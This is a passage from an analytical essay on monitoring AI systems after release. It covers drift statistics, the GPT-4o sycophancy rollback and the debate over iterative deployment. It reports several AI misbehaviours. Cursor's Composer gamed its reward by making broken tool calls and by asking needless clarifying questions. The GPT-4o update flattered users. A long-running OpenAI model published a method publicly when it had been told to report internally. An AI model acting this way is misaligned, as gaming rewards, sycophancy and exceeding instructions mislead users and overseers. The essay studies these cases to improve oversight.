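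Training on real use also produced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

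The other case was harder to spot. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good assistant asks when an instruction is ambiguous, so no single question would have looked wrong. Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often the model made edits, and it changed the reward to stabilise the rate. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate would otherwise have fallen steeply.

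They argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work is not done. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report," they write. This is plausible for faults that annoy programmers, but less so for faults they like or do not notice, such as a security hole in code that runs well. Users can also reward a model for flattering them, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

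In both cases, monitoring was part of the training process. Cursor could not have postponed it until after development, because development consisted of repeated deployment. The tests in step 4 could not have replaced monitoring either, at least for the clarifying questions, which the company caught only by watching the model in use.

### Every response is another release

A team that finds a fault through monitoring can return to an older version, add a filter, change the prompt or retrain the model. Each of these fixes gives users a different version of the system, so it is also a deployment and may introduce new faults. For example, Cursor's change to Composer's reward could have made the model edit too readily.

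A company still needs to monitor its system after a rollback. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept old or simple models ready as substitutes, and one said the important thing was to keep some model running, even a less profitable one. But conditions have changed since the company last used the old version. If Airbnb restored last month's assistant with last month's documents, the drafts would follow last month's refund policy.

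Many teams also release new versions on a schedule, whether or not they have found a fault. In the interview study, teams retrained at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and nobody reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team's model took three to four hours to train, so the team started each run when the last one finished. Another retrained every day so it would not have to worry about drift. A deployer may not control the pace of releases. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops found it hard to keep up with rapid releases from vendors.

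Each release also resets the baseline, the earlier performance with which the team compares the current version. If the team always compares a new version with the previous one, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each version raises the rate of wrong refunds by 0.05 percentage points. To detect one such step, from 1 per cent to 1.05, the team would need more than 600,000 cases per group, so every version would probably pass. After ten versions the rate would be 1.5 per cent, a rise the team could have detected with 7,700 cases per group by comparing the tenth version with the original.

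Lindon and colleagues mention a strong concern at Netflix about small losses adding up in this way. One remedy is to keep a small random group of users on an old version for months and compare each new version with both that group and its predecessor. Those users miss the improvements, however, and a company should not keep anyone on a version with a known security flaw. Fixed test questions with known answers can be used instead without withholding improvements from anyone, but they cannot show how users' behaviour has changed.

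### Harm that appears after the version has gone

Suppose Composer writes a function that slowly uses up memory, and a customer's server crashes two days later. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could have released nine or ten more by then, so it would be looking for a fault in a model it no longer runs.

If Cursor had recorded which checkpoint wrote the function, an engineer could trace this crash. But some harms have no single origin. After a week, a programmer might find that her code has become hard to maintain, or that she has stopped reading the model's edits carefully. By then she could have used more than 30 checkpoints, and no record would show which was responsible. She might know only that she was using "Composer 1.5", a name that covers many of them.

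A company with enough traffic can detect an immediate fault in seconds, as Netflix did, but more users would not shorten the wait for a harm that takes two days to appear. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that it took at least two weeks to find out whether the model's predictions had been right, and complained that "nobody is solving the label lag problem". On Cursor's schedule, 67 versions would come out in two weeks.

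The statistics also become harder to interpret. Lindon and Kallus's method makes the standard assumption that everyone in the treatment group receives the same treatment. If Cursor compared users of its latest checkpoints with users of a fixed old one, the first group would receive nine or ten different models in two days. The company could still learn whether its constant updates were doing good overall, but not which update to withdraw.

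Cursor could look for delayed harm by keeping a random group of users on each of a few selected checkpoints for a week. This would allow time for the harm to appear, and each group would have used only one version. Other users could still receive updates every five hours, but they would already have been exposed to any slow-appearing fault by the time the company learned about it. If the possible harm were serious, slowing down the releases would be safer.

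Cursor currently gets feedback from users within about an hour of an edit, because most sessions are short. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user every few hours or less often. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, since the user will judge a finished piece of work. It may also arrive after the checkpoint that did the work has been replaced, which would weaken the main technical reason for a five-hour cycle.

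Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026, according to LeadDev. InfoQ reported that people noticed different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the complaints together suggested a vague, gradual decline that was at first hard to tell from normal variation.

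The last change, the instruction to be less wordy, limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic later found in broader tests that this instruction had lowered quality by 3 per cent. The company now says that every change to the system prompt will have to pass a broad set of tests for each model, and that more of its employees will use the same build as the public, according to The Decoder. The testing requirement adds a separate check on prompt changes, which are easy to treat as minor edits.

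### The case for a named decision

Even when deployment and monitoring run together, one good reason to treat them as separate stages is to keep track of who is responsible for each. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) includes the principle that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable. When a named person approves a release, a customer or a court can ask what that person knew and why they went ahead. In a loop that runs by itself, the engineer who wrote the reward, the one who chose the tests and the manager who wanted faster releases could each say that somebody else had made the decision to release.

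A separate decision also forces a team to agree on what counts as good enough. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that everyone working on one model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, which made faults hard to trace until the company introduced a standard version. Another company made its engineers queue their changes and evaluated them in order. This slowed everyone down, but the engineer who described this thought the delay was worth it to keep bad models from users.

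If four or five releases a day are too many for a person to review properly, that person could instead approve the rule that software follows to release each version, which sets the tests, the thresholds and the limits on what may change. Some regulators already approve certain changes in advance in a similar way. Whoever approved the rule would be responsible for the releases made under it. However, a rule covers only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and nobody had thought to test for Composer's clarifying questions. A person therefore also needs the authority to stop the loop.

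Attribution is the other reason to keep the stages distinct, at least in the records. Lu and colleagues note that an organisation can examine who was accountable for what if it keeps the history of its data, model and code. For a system that changes often, a useful release record would include what changed in each version, the person or rule that approved it, and which users had it and when. The monitoring record would hold the measurements, each with its version number and baseline. If the team merged the two records into a single chart of quality over time, it would see when quality fell but would have to guess which change came before the fall.

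Some of the teams in the interview study had lost this history. One engineer described parts of a system that nobody touched because the person who understood them had left the company. Another said it was hard to have great expectations of some old, poorly documented models. That team had no baseline, so it could not have known whether the models were getting worse.

Good records do not always show which change caused a problem. If two changes reach the same users on the same afternoon and quality falls that evening, the records will show two possible causes. The team then has to withdraw one change at a time or give each to a separate group of users, and both of those are new deployments.

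## Why testing before release is not enough

Developers can test a version for months and still discover a serious fault within days of releasing it. The argument for continued monitoring has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests before release cover only a sample of the conditions that a system could meet.
2. People use the system in conditions outside that sample.
3. Some of the failures that happen there do serious harm.
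4. The developer or deployer can find and correct some of these failures in time to prevent further harm.
5. Somebody should therefore keep measuring the system after its release.

This conclusion applies only to systems that a company has already decided to release. It does not show that a company should release a system to learn about it. OpenAI has defended that stronger claim for years under the name "iterative deployment", and several common objections to monitoring are really objections to it.

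### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 test questions without a failure. If every answer has the same probability $p$ of failing, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the rate that would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time:

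$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a chatbot passes every test, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03 per cent. If people used the chatbot a million times a day, it could still fail 300 times a day, or about once every five minutes. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the developer cannot tell from these tests. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

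Even that bound is optimistic, because real tests are seldom independent. If the 10,000 questions were 100 questions, each worded in 100 different ways, and the wording made no difference, the developer would in effect have only 100 tests. The bound would then be 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that whoever marks the answers recognises every failure. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users could still pass if it got every fact right. Rao and colleagues also point out that a model may respond quite differently to the same input on different occasions, so one good answer does not show that the model will always answer that question well.

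More testing helps with all of this, particularly for a narrow system. A model that scores loan applications from twenty fields on a form is much easier to test thoroughly than a chatbot that accepts any text.

### Conditions that nobody tested

The rule of three applies only if the test questions resemble what users will ask, and developers have often guessed wrong. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews two years of giving outside programmers access to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. OpenAI employees had worried most about political disinformation, and had even limited the length of the model's outputs because people running earlier influence operations had written long articles. A pilot study later found that the length limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules.

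OpenAI caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected. Some promoted dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. The company also found that existing academic tests often did not reflect these risks. Some tests used multiple-choice questions, although users asked the model to write freely, and some used prompts in a different style from real ones. OpenAI had a commercial interest in concluding that developers learn a lot from deployment, but these findings are fairly credible because the company was admitting mistakes.

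Some models can also recognise a test, according to Rao and colleagues, and may behave differently when they do.

Because people's habits change, testing each new version on real conversations from the previous one can narrow the gap between testing and real use but not close it. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. A sample of conversations from the previous year would have contained too few of these requests.

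Not every failure in unfamiliar conditions matters. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, which harmed nobody. If Airbnb's assistant promised the wrong refund in 0.03 per cent of 200,000 cases a month, 60 guests would be affected, and the company could pay them what it owed. Giving 60 people dangerous medical advice would be much more serious, even though the failure rate was the same. The amount of monitoring a system needs therefore depends on how severe its failures could be, as well as how many there are.

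Monitoring also relies on samples, but they can come from actual use. If employees reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a day and found no failures in 30 days, the upper bound would fall to 0.001 per cent, or ten failures a day at a million daily uses. This bound holds only if the version and its use stay the same during the month and the reviewers know what to look for.

### The GPT-4o update

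OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and published an unusually full account of its decisions, which makes the case useful for testing the argument.

OpenAI makes such updates by training an existing model further. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses, then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model.

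The April update included changes to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The company then put the combined model through its usual checks:

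| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Employees' impressions after spending significant time with the model | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
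| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. The good result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to win the approval that the test measured.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold the update back, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Employees watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the update.

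Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and A/B test results are good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be minor.

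### A missed warning or a need for monitoring?

In this case, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although employees had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, the company's own rules discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A few hundred questions in which a user is plainly wrong and asks for agreement would probably have revealed the fault. The case may seem to show instead that OpenAI should have listened to its testers, and the programmer Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule them.

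OpenAI could therefore have tested for the fault, so the case is only weak evidence that testing cannot catch some failures.

The warning was less clear at the time than it is in hindsight. The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about every second update, blocking the launch each time would delay many good updates. But the company could have kept the update to a small share of users while somebody investigated what felt wrong.

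The case is better evidence that a company can find and correct some failures in time. OpenAI noticed the problem within about three days of starting the rollout and had restored the old version within about five. Without monitoring, the fault would probably have lasted longer. People make mistakes in choosing tests and interpreting the results, so a company needs monitoring even for faults that better tests would have caught.

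A warning did stop a later model before release, so no member of the public had to encounter the fault first. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

### How OpenAI came to defend iterative deployment

OpenAI's thinking about gradual release goes back to GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI published only a much smaller one because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. In May it published a second, larger version and shared the two largest with selected partners. It called this "staged release" and said it was meant to give people time to study the models and to evaluate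 the effects of each stage.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after first announcing it. According to the company's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The next smaller model scored 6.72, so the extra risk seemed small. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the models to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its evidence was limited because it could not see how people used the models they had downloaded.

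OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and let customers send requests to its servers through an API, an interface for other programs. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, smaller businesses could not easily run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. It reviewed applications before they went live, ended access for harmful uses, and planned to admit more customers over time. Safety and commercial interest were both reasons to release the model this way, so it is hard to judge how much each mattered.

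By 2023 OpenAI had turned this practice into a general principle. The company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", although it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it applied the principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that companies should deploy weaker systems first, so that society could adapt and nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". It also said it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

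In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This reasoning depends on gradual progress, because people can learn about the next system from the current one when the two are similar in capability, but those lessons may not carry over if capabilities jump. OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution, suited to a world in which AGI arrives suddenly.

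Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to this history. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and that nobody had based it on a belief in sudden progress (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

The earlier documents support Brundage. In 2019 OpenAI justified its caution by the risk of misuse, not by any theory about how AGI would arrive. A year before the disputed post, in a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described GPT-2 as a success for staged release and said that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model. The dispute matters because it affects whether those who want to wait between stages have to justify the delay. They do if the GPT-2 release was merely overcautious,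 but not if it was an early case of iterative deployment, where pausing between stages is part of the method.

In its July 2026 post about the long-running model it had paused during internal use, OpenAI described the doctrine more cautiously. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," the company wrote, so it would combine tests before deployment with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or return to an earlier version. This is close to the five-step argument above, but it does not assume that the first users must be members of the public.

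### The public as test subjects

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He argued that gradual rollouts can expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it.

This is not a convincing objection to monitoring, because users are exposed to a released system whether or not anybody is watching, and monitoring can shorten the exposure. It is, however, a good objection to releasing a system in order to learn from it. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are in one and have agreed to take part, whereas most ChatGPT users did not know in April 2025 that they had received a new version. Testing with volunteers would partly answer the objection, but it would not protect people who are harmed by a system they never use, such as those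 who receive its spam.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Politico podcast in October 2026 that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to decide how widely to use it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*. He could not promise that there would be no major cyberattacks or fraud, but he expected the good to far outweigh the bad. Even if it does, the benefits may not go to the people who are harmed.

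In November Altman went further and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Even if this is true, it does not settle how many people should be involved. OpenAI found the problems with its long-running model through limited internal use. A small, informed group can provide much of the contact with reality that a developer needs, though probably not the variety that 500 million users would.

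### Harm that nobody can undo

Monitoring can shorten a fault, but it cannot prevent the first failure. If a chatbot fails 300 times a day, and the company takes one day to find the fault and another to restore the old version, the chatbot will fail 600 times. That may be tolerable if the failures are wrong refunds, but monitoring does not help if a single failure would be catastrophic.

OpenAI's July 2026 post describes a small case in which the effects of a model's action outlasted the correction. The company had told the long-running model to report its results internally, but the model also posted a new method on the public page of a contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but closing the entry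 would have been just as ineffective if the model had published something dangerous.

Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance against very rare disasters. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion tests without a disaster to show that one would occur in fewer than one use in a billion. For harm of this kind, the developer has to limit what the system can do or who can use it, or decide not to release it. OpenAI accepts this in principle. Its 2025 post mentions restricting a dangerous system to trusted users or controlled environments, or releasing only the tools and technologies the system develops. Altman likewise told Politico that he does not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI.

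Supporters of iterative deployment reply that experience with weaker systems reveals problems while the harm from mistakes is still tolerable, which is reasonable when successive systems are similar. But Robert Trager, a co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be that small. Experience with less persistent predecessors gave little warning of how the long-running model would behave, which supports his doubt.

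Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to correct. OpenAI and Microsoft could detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 because the hackers had to send their requests to a company's servers. OpenAI told the US government that this would have been impossible if it had published the weights, since the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. A malicious user with the weights can often remove the safeguards as well.

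A gradual release does not help if the weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left little time for research on potential harms, which generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

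A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can still monitor how it performs and replace it if necessary. Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers study the model's internals, and they may find faults that the developer missed. But the developer can no longer correct or withdraw every copy, and those who misuse the model have no reason to monitor themselves. More of the safety work therefore has to happen before publication. OpenAI's submission recommends that developers test versions they have modified in ways a malicious user might try.

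### Monitoring as an excuse

A company that expects to fix faults after release may look less carefully for them beforehand. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called OpenAI's 2025 post "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation. Brundage worried that the post implied a company should act only on overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and otherwise "just keep shipping".

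Participants in NIST's workshops listed competitive pressure among the barriers to proper oversight. A tester's vague doubt also carries less weight when the people deciding on a release all believe they can reverse a bad update in a day. OpenAI did not say that such a belief influenced its decision about GPT-4o, but the belief would have made the launch easier to justify.

One reasonable way to judge a company is by whether it could have caught a fault with little effort before release, and by what it did after finding one. By this standard, OpenAI did badly when it released the GPT-4o update without a sycophancy test, and better when it later added one. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence that monitoring has not entirely replaced testing at OpenAI, although the company was under heavy outside pressure by then.

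OpenAI has also begun to run some checks earlier. Altman said in September 2026 that older safety frameworks had focused largely on deploying finished models, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. In addition to its checks before release, the company now prepares a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before some reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

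凤凰网 reported that in November OpenAI said it was bringing in independent researchers from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations to evaluate its models' safety. If these researchers can publish their findings, they could say whether OpenAI itself should have caught a fault that users discovered.

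## Why a system that passed its tests can get worse

A system can pass a fair and thorough test and still make more mistakes a year later. To see why, take a system that gives one answer to each input. Let $x$ be a kind of input, such as a guest's request for a refund, $y$ the correct answer, and $f(x)$ the system's answer. Its accuracy is

$$A=\sum_x P(x)\,P\big(y=f(x)\mid x\big)$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of inputs of each kind, and the other factor is the chance that the system answers that kind correctly. A test before release estimates $A$ for one period. Accuracy can change afterwards only if the mix of inputs changes, the correct answers change, or somebody changes the system. The system's own output can also cause the first two changes, which makes four causes in all.

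| What changes | Example | Can a comparison of old and new inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, $P(x)$ | A storm brings more disputed cancellations | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| The correct answer to the same input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Airbnb adopts a new refund policy | No |
| Inputs or outcomes, because of the system's output | A bank's high risk score leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely | Sometimes |
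| The system itself, $f$ | A supplier updates its language model | No |

Statisticians call the first cause covariate shift and the second concept drift, although some researchers use "concept drift" for any change in the data over time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but looks the same whenever it occurs. The paper's example is flu in winter. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with flu have a fever and 20 per cent of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu, a patient with a fever has a 31 per cent chance of having flu. If three patients in ten have flu, that chance rises to 63 per cent. More patients also have fevers, so label shift changes both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$.

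### What a drift alarm can detect

The simplest way to look for drift is to sort inputs into categories and compare their shares now with their shares at the baseline. According to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), the dominant tool in industry is the population stability index (PSI), which is also widely used in credit scoring. If $q_j$ is the baseline share of category $j$ and $p_j$ is its share now, then

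$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The index is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. By a customary rule of thumb, described in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value under 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2.

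Suppose that half of the cases that reach Airbnb's assistant are easy, such as requests for a receipt, and half are hard, such as disputed cancellations. The assistant drafts a correct reply in 95 per cent of easy cases and 70 per cent of hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 82.5 per cent. Then the mix moves from 50/50 to 40/60. The assistant is as good as before at each kind of case, but its overall accuracy falls to

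$$0.4\times 0.95+0.6\times 0.70=0.80$$

At 200,000 cases a month, this means 5,000 more wrong drafts. The index is

$$(0.4-0.5)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}+(0.6-0.5)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}\approx 0.04$$

which is well under the customary alarm line. Hard cases would have to reach about 66 per cent of the total before the index crossed 0.1, and by then accuracy would be below 79 per cent. If the mix moved equally far in the other direction, the team would get the same alarm, although accuracy would have risen to more than 86 per cent. The index measures how far the mix has moved and takes no account of whether the new mix is easier or harder.

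The customary thresholds also don't account for sample size. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring* builds on a 2021 result by the statisticians Yurdakul and Naranjo. They showed that if nothing has really changed, the index multiplied by $nm/(n+m)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ and $m$ are the two sample sizes and $r$ is the number of categories.

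For the assistant, with two categories and 10,000 cases in each sample, the index would exceed 0.0008 by chance one time in twenty, so a value of 0.04 would clearly show a real change. But with ten categories and 100 cases in each sample, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about five times in six. A team that calculated its alarm threshold from its sample size would avoid both missing real changes and raising false alarms.

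Small categories can also distort the index. A category that grew from 0.5 to 8 per cent of all cases would by itself add about 0.2 to it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such category can dominate the index and set off false alarms. If a category is entirely new, the index becomes infinite. An alternative measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, cannot exceed $\ln 2$, but it is less sensitive to real changes.

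A conversation with a chatbot doesn't come with ready-made categories, such as the income bands in a loan application. A team can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or an image. Dolin and colleagues note that longer lists require more data and can make a test less likely to detect a real change. Rao and colleagues name drift detection as an open challenge in monitoring AI systems.

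### When only the right answer changes

Now suppose the mix of cases stays at 50/50, but Airbnb changes its policy on disputed cancellations and nobody updates the assistant. Its accuracy falls from 70 to 50 per cent on hard cases and to 72.5 per cent overall. The index stays at zero because guests are sending the same messages as before. The loss is four times as large as in the first example, but no comparison of inputs could reveal it.

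A well-known medical case involved both kinds of change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model made by the software company Epic that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed which patients were in hospital and what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had begun to give false alerts.

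*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that nurses raised the problem. The study counted the same model's alerts in four health systems and compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

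These numbers show that nurses had many more alerts to deal with, but not that the model had become less accurate. The patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate accuracy, which would have required knowing which patients really had sepsis. They also point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital with too few staff, so pausing the model could have been reasonable whether or not its accuracy had fallen.

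Slower changes can also reduce accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case than it would have in 2008 to 2010 and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A ward would hardly notice the difference from day to day, but a hospital that admitted 5,000 such patients would miss 50 more cases.

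### Ground truth that comes late

To detect a change in the correct answers, a team needs ground truth, which it often has to wait or pay for. A bank learns whether a borrower will default only over the term of the loan. If the bank refuses the loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a series of formal tests with known error rates. The first tests ask whether the data have changed. If they have, another test asks whether the change has harmed the model. If $M_0$ is the model's accuracy before release, $M_1$ its accuracy now, and $\tau$ the largest fall that the hospital will tolerate, the two hypotheses are

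$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau$$

and the hospital acts only if the data are strong enough to reject $H_0$. The margin $\tau$ should be the smallest fall that would matter to patients, which keeps the hospital from reacting to a real but trivial change. Another version compares $M_1$ with a fixed minimum. A hospital may want both, since a model could fall noticeably and still meet the minimum, or could lose very little and drop just below it.

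Dolin and colleagues also suggest recording whether each prediction was right and testing whether the distribution of errors across patients has changed. This test could detect a model that had become worse for older patients and better for younger ones, even if its overall accuracy had stayed the same.

All of these performance tests require labels, meaning the ground truth for individual cases. A team would need about 3,800 labelled cases from before the change and as many from after it to confirm that the assistant's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. People would have to review those cases, which is expensive.

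A team can reduce the amount of labelling by choosing which cases to label. If the assistant's accuracy on hard cases fell from 70 to 50 per cent, a random sample of all cases would need about 270 from each period to detect the fall. A sample of hard cases alone would need about 90. However, a team that labelled only hard cases would miss any decline in the easy ones. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that select the most informative cases while keeping the test's error rate valid. A reviewer who just picked suspicious cases could not guarantee a valid error rate.

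A team can also use a substitute for the final outcome. Hospitals sometimes use billing codes or laboratory results, or judge a model that predicts readmission within 90 days by readmissions within 30 days. These substitutes can themselves become unreliable. Finlayson and colleagues mention that when American hospitals received different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death, they recorded more diagnoses of sepsis. A team that relied on those records could wrongly conclude that more patients had sepsis.

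If only the mix of inputs has changed, a team needs no new labels. It can take the old accuracy for each kind of case and recalculate the average with the new shares, as in the example of the assistant. This works only if the correct answers have stayed the same, and Dolin and colleagues say that hospitals typically cannot verify this without testing. Wherever correct answers might change, a team therefore seems to need at least a small, regular sample of labelled cases.

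Dolin and colleagues considered three alternatives to their tests. A model that learns continually can adapt quickly, but it needs frequent labels and gives the hospital no fixed version to examine. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred, but it needs reliable prior assumptions, which hospitals seldom have. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and signals a problem when the sets become too large, but the model may already have deteriorated by then.

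In their paper, they argue for a general approach but leave several parts of it as open problems, including how to find the patients most affected by a decline. They consider only predictive models and leave large language models to later work.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can change the outcome it was meant to forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it judges likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely. Even a model that was accurate on past loans will underestimate the risk of the loans the bank makes using it.

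To describe this, Perdomo and colleagues write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers and $D(\theta)$ for the data that result when people act on that model's predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed set of conditions $D$. Here the conditions depend on the model, so the error that matters, which they call the performative risk, is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

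$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

When a bank's lending model changes the data, the bank usually responds by retraining on its latest loans. Each new model then changes the data again, so it is unclear in advance whether the process will ever stabilize.

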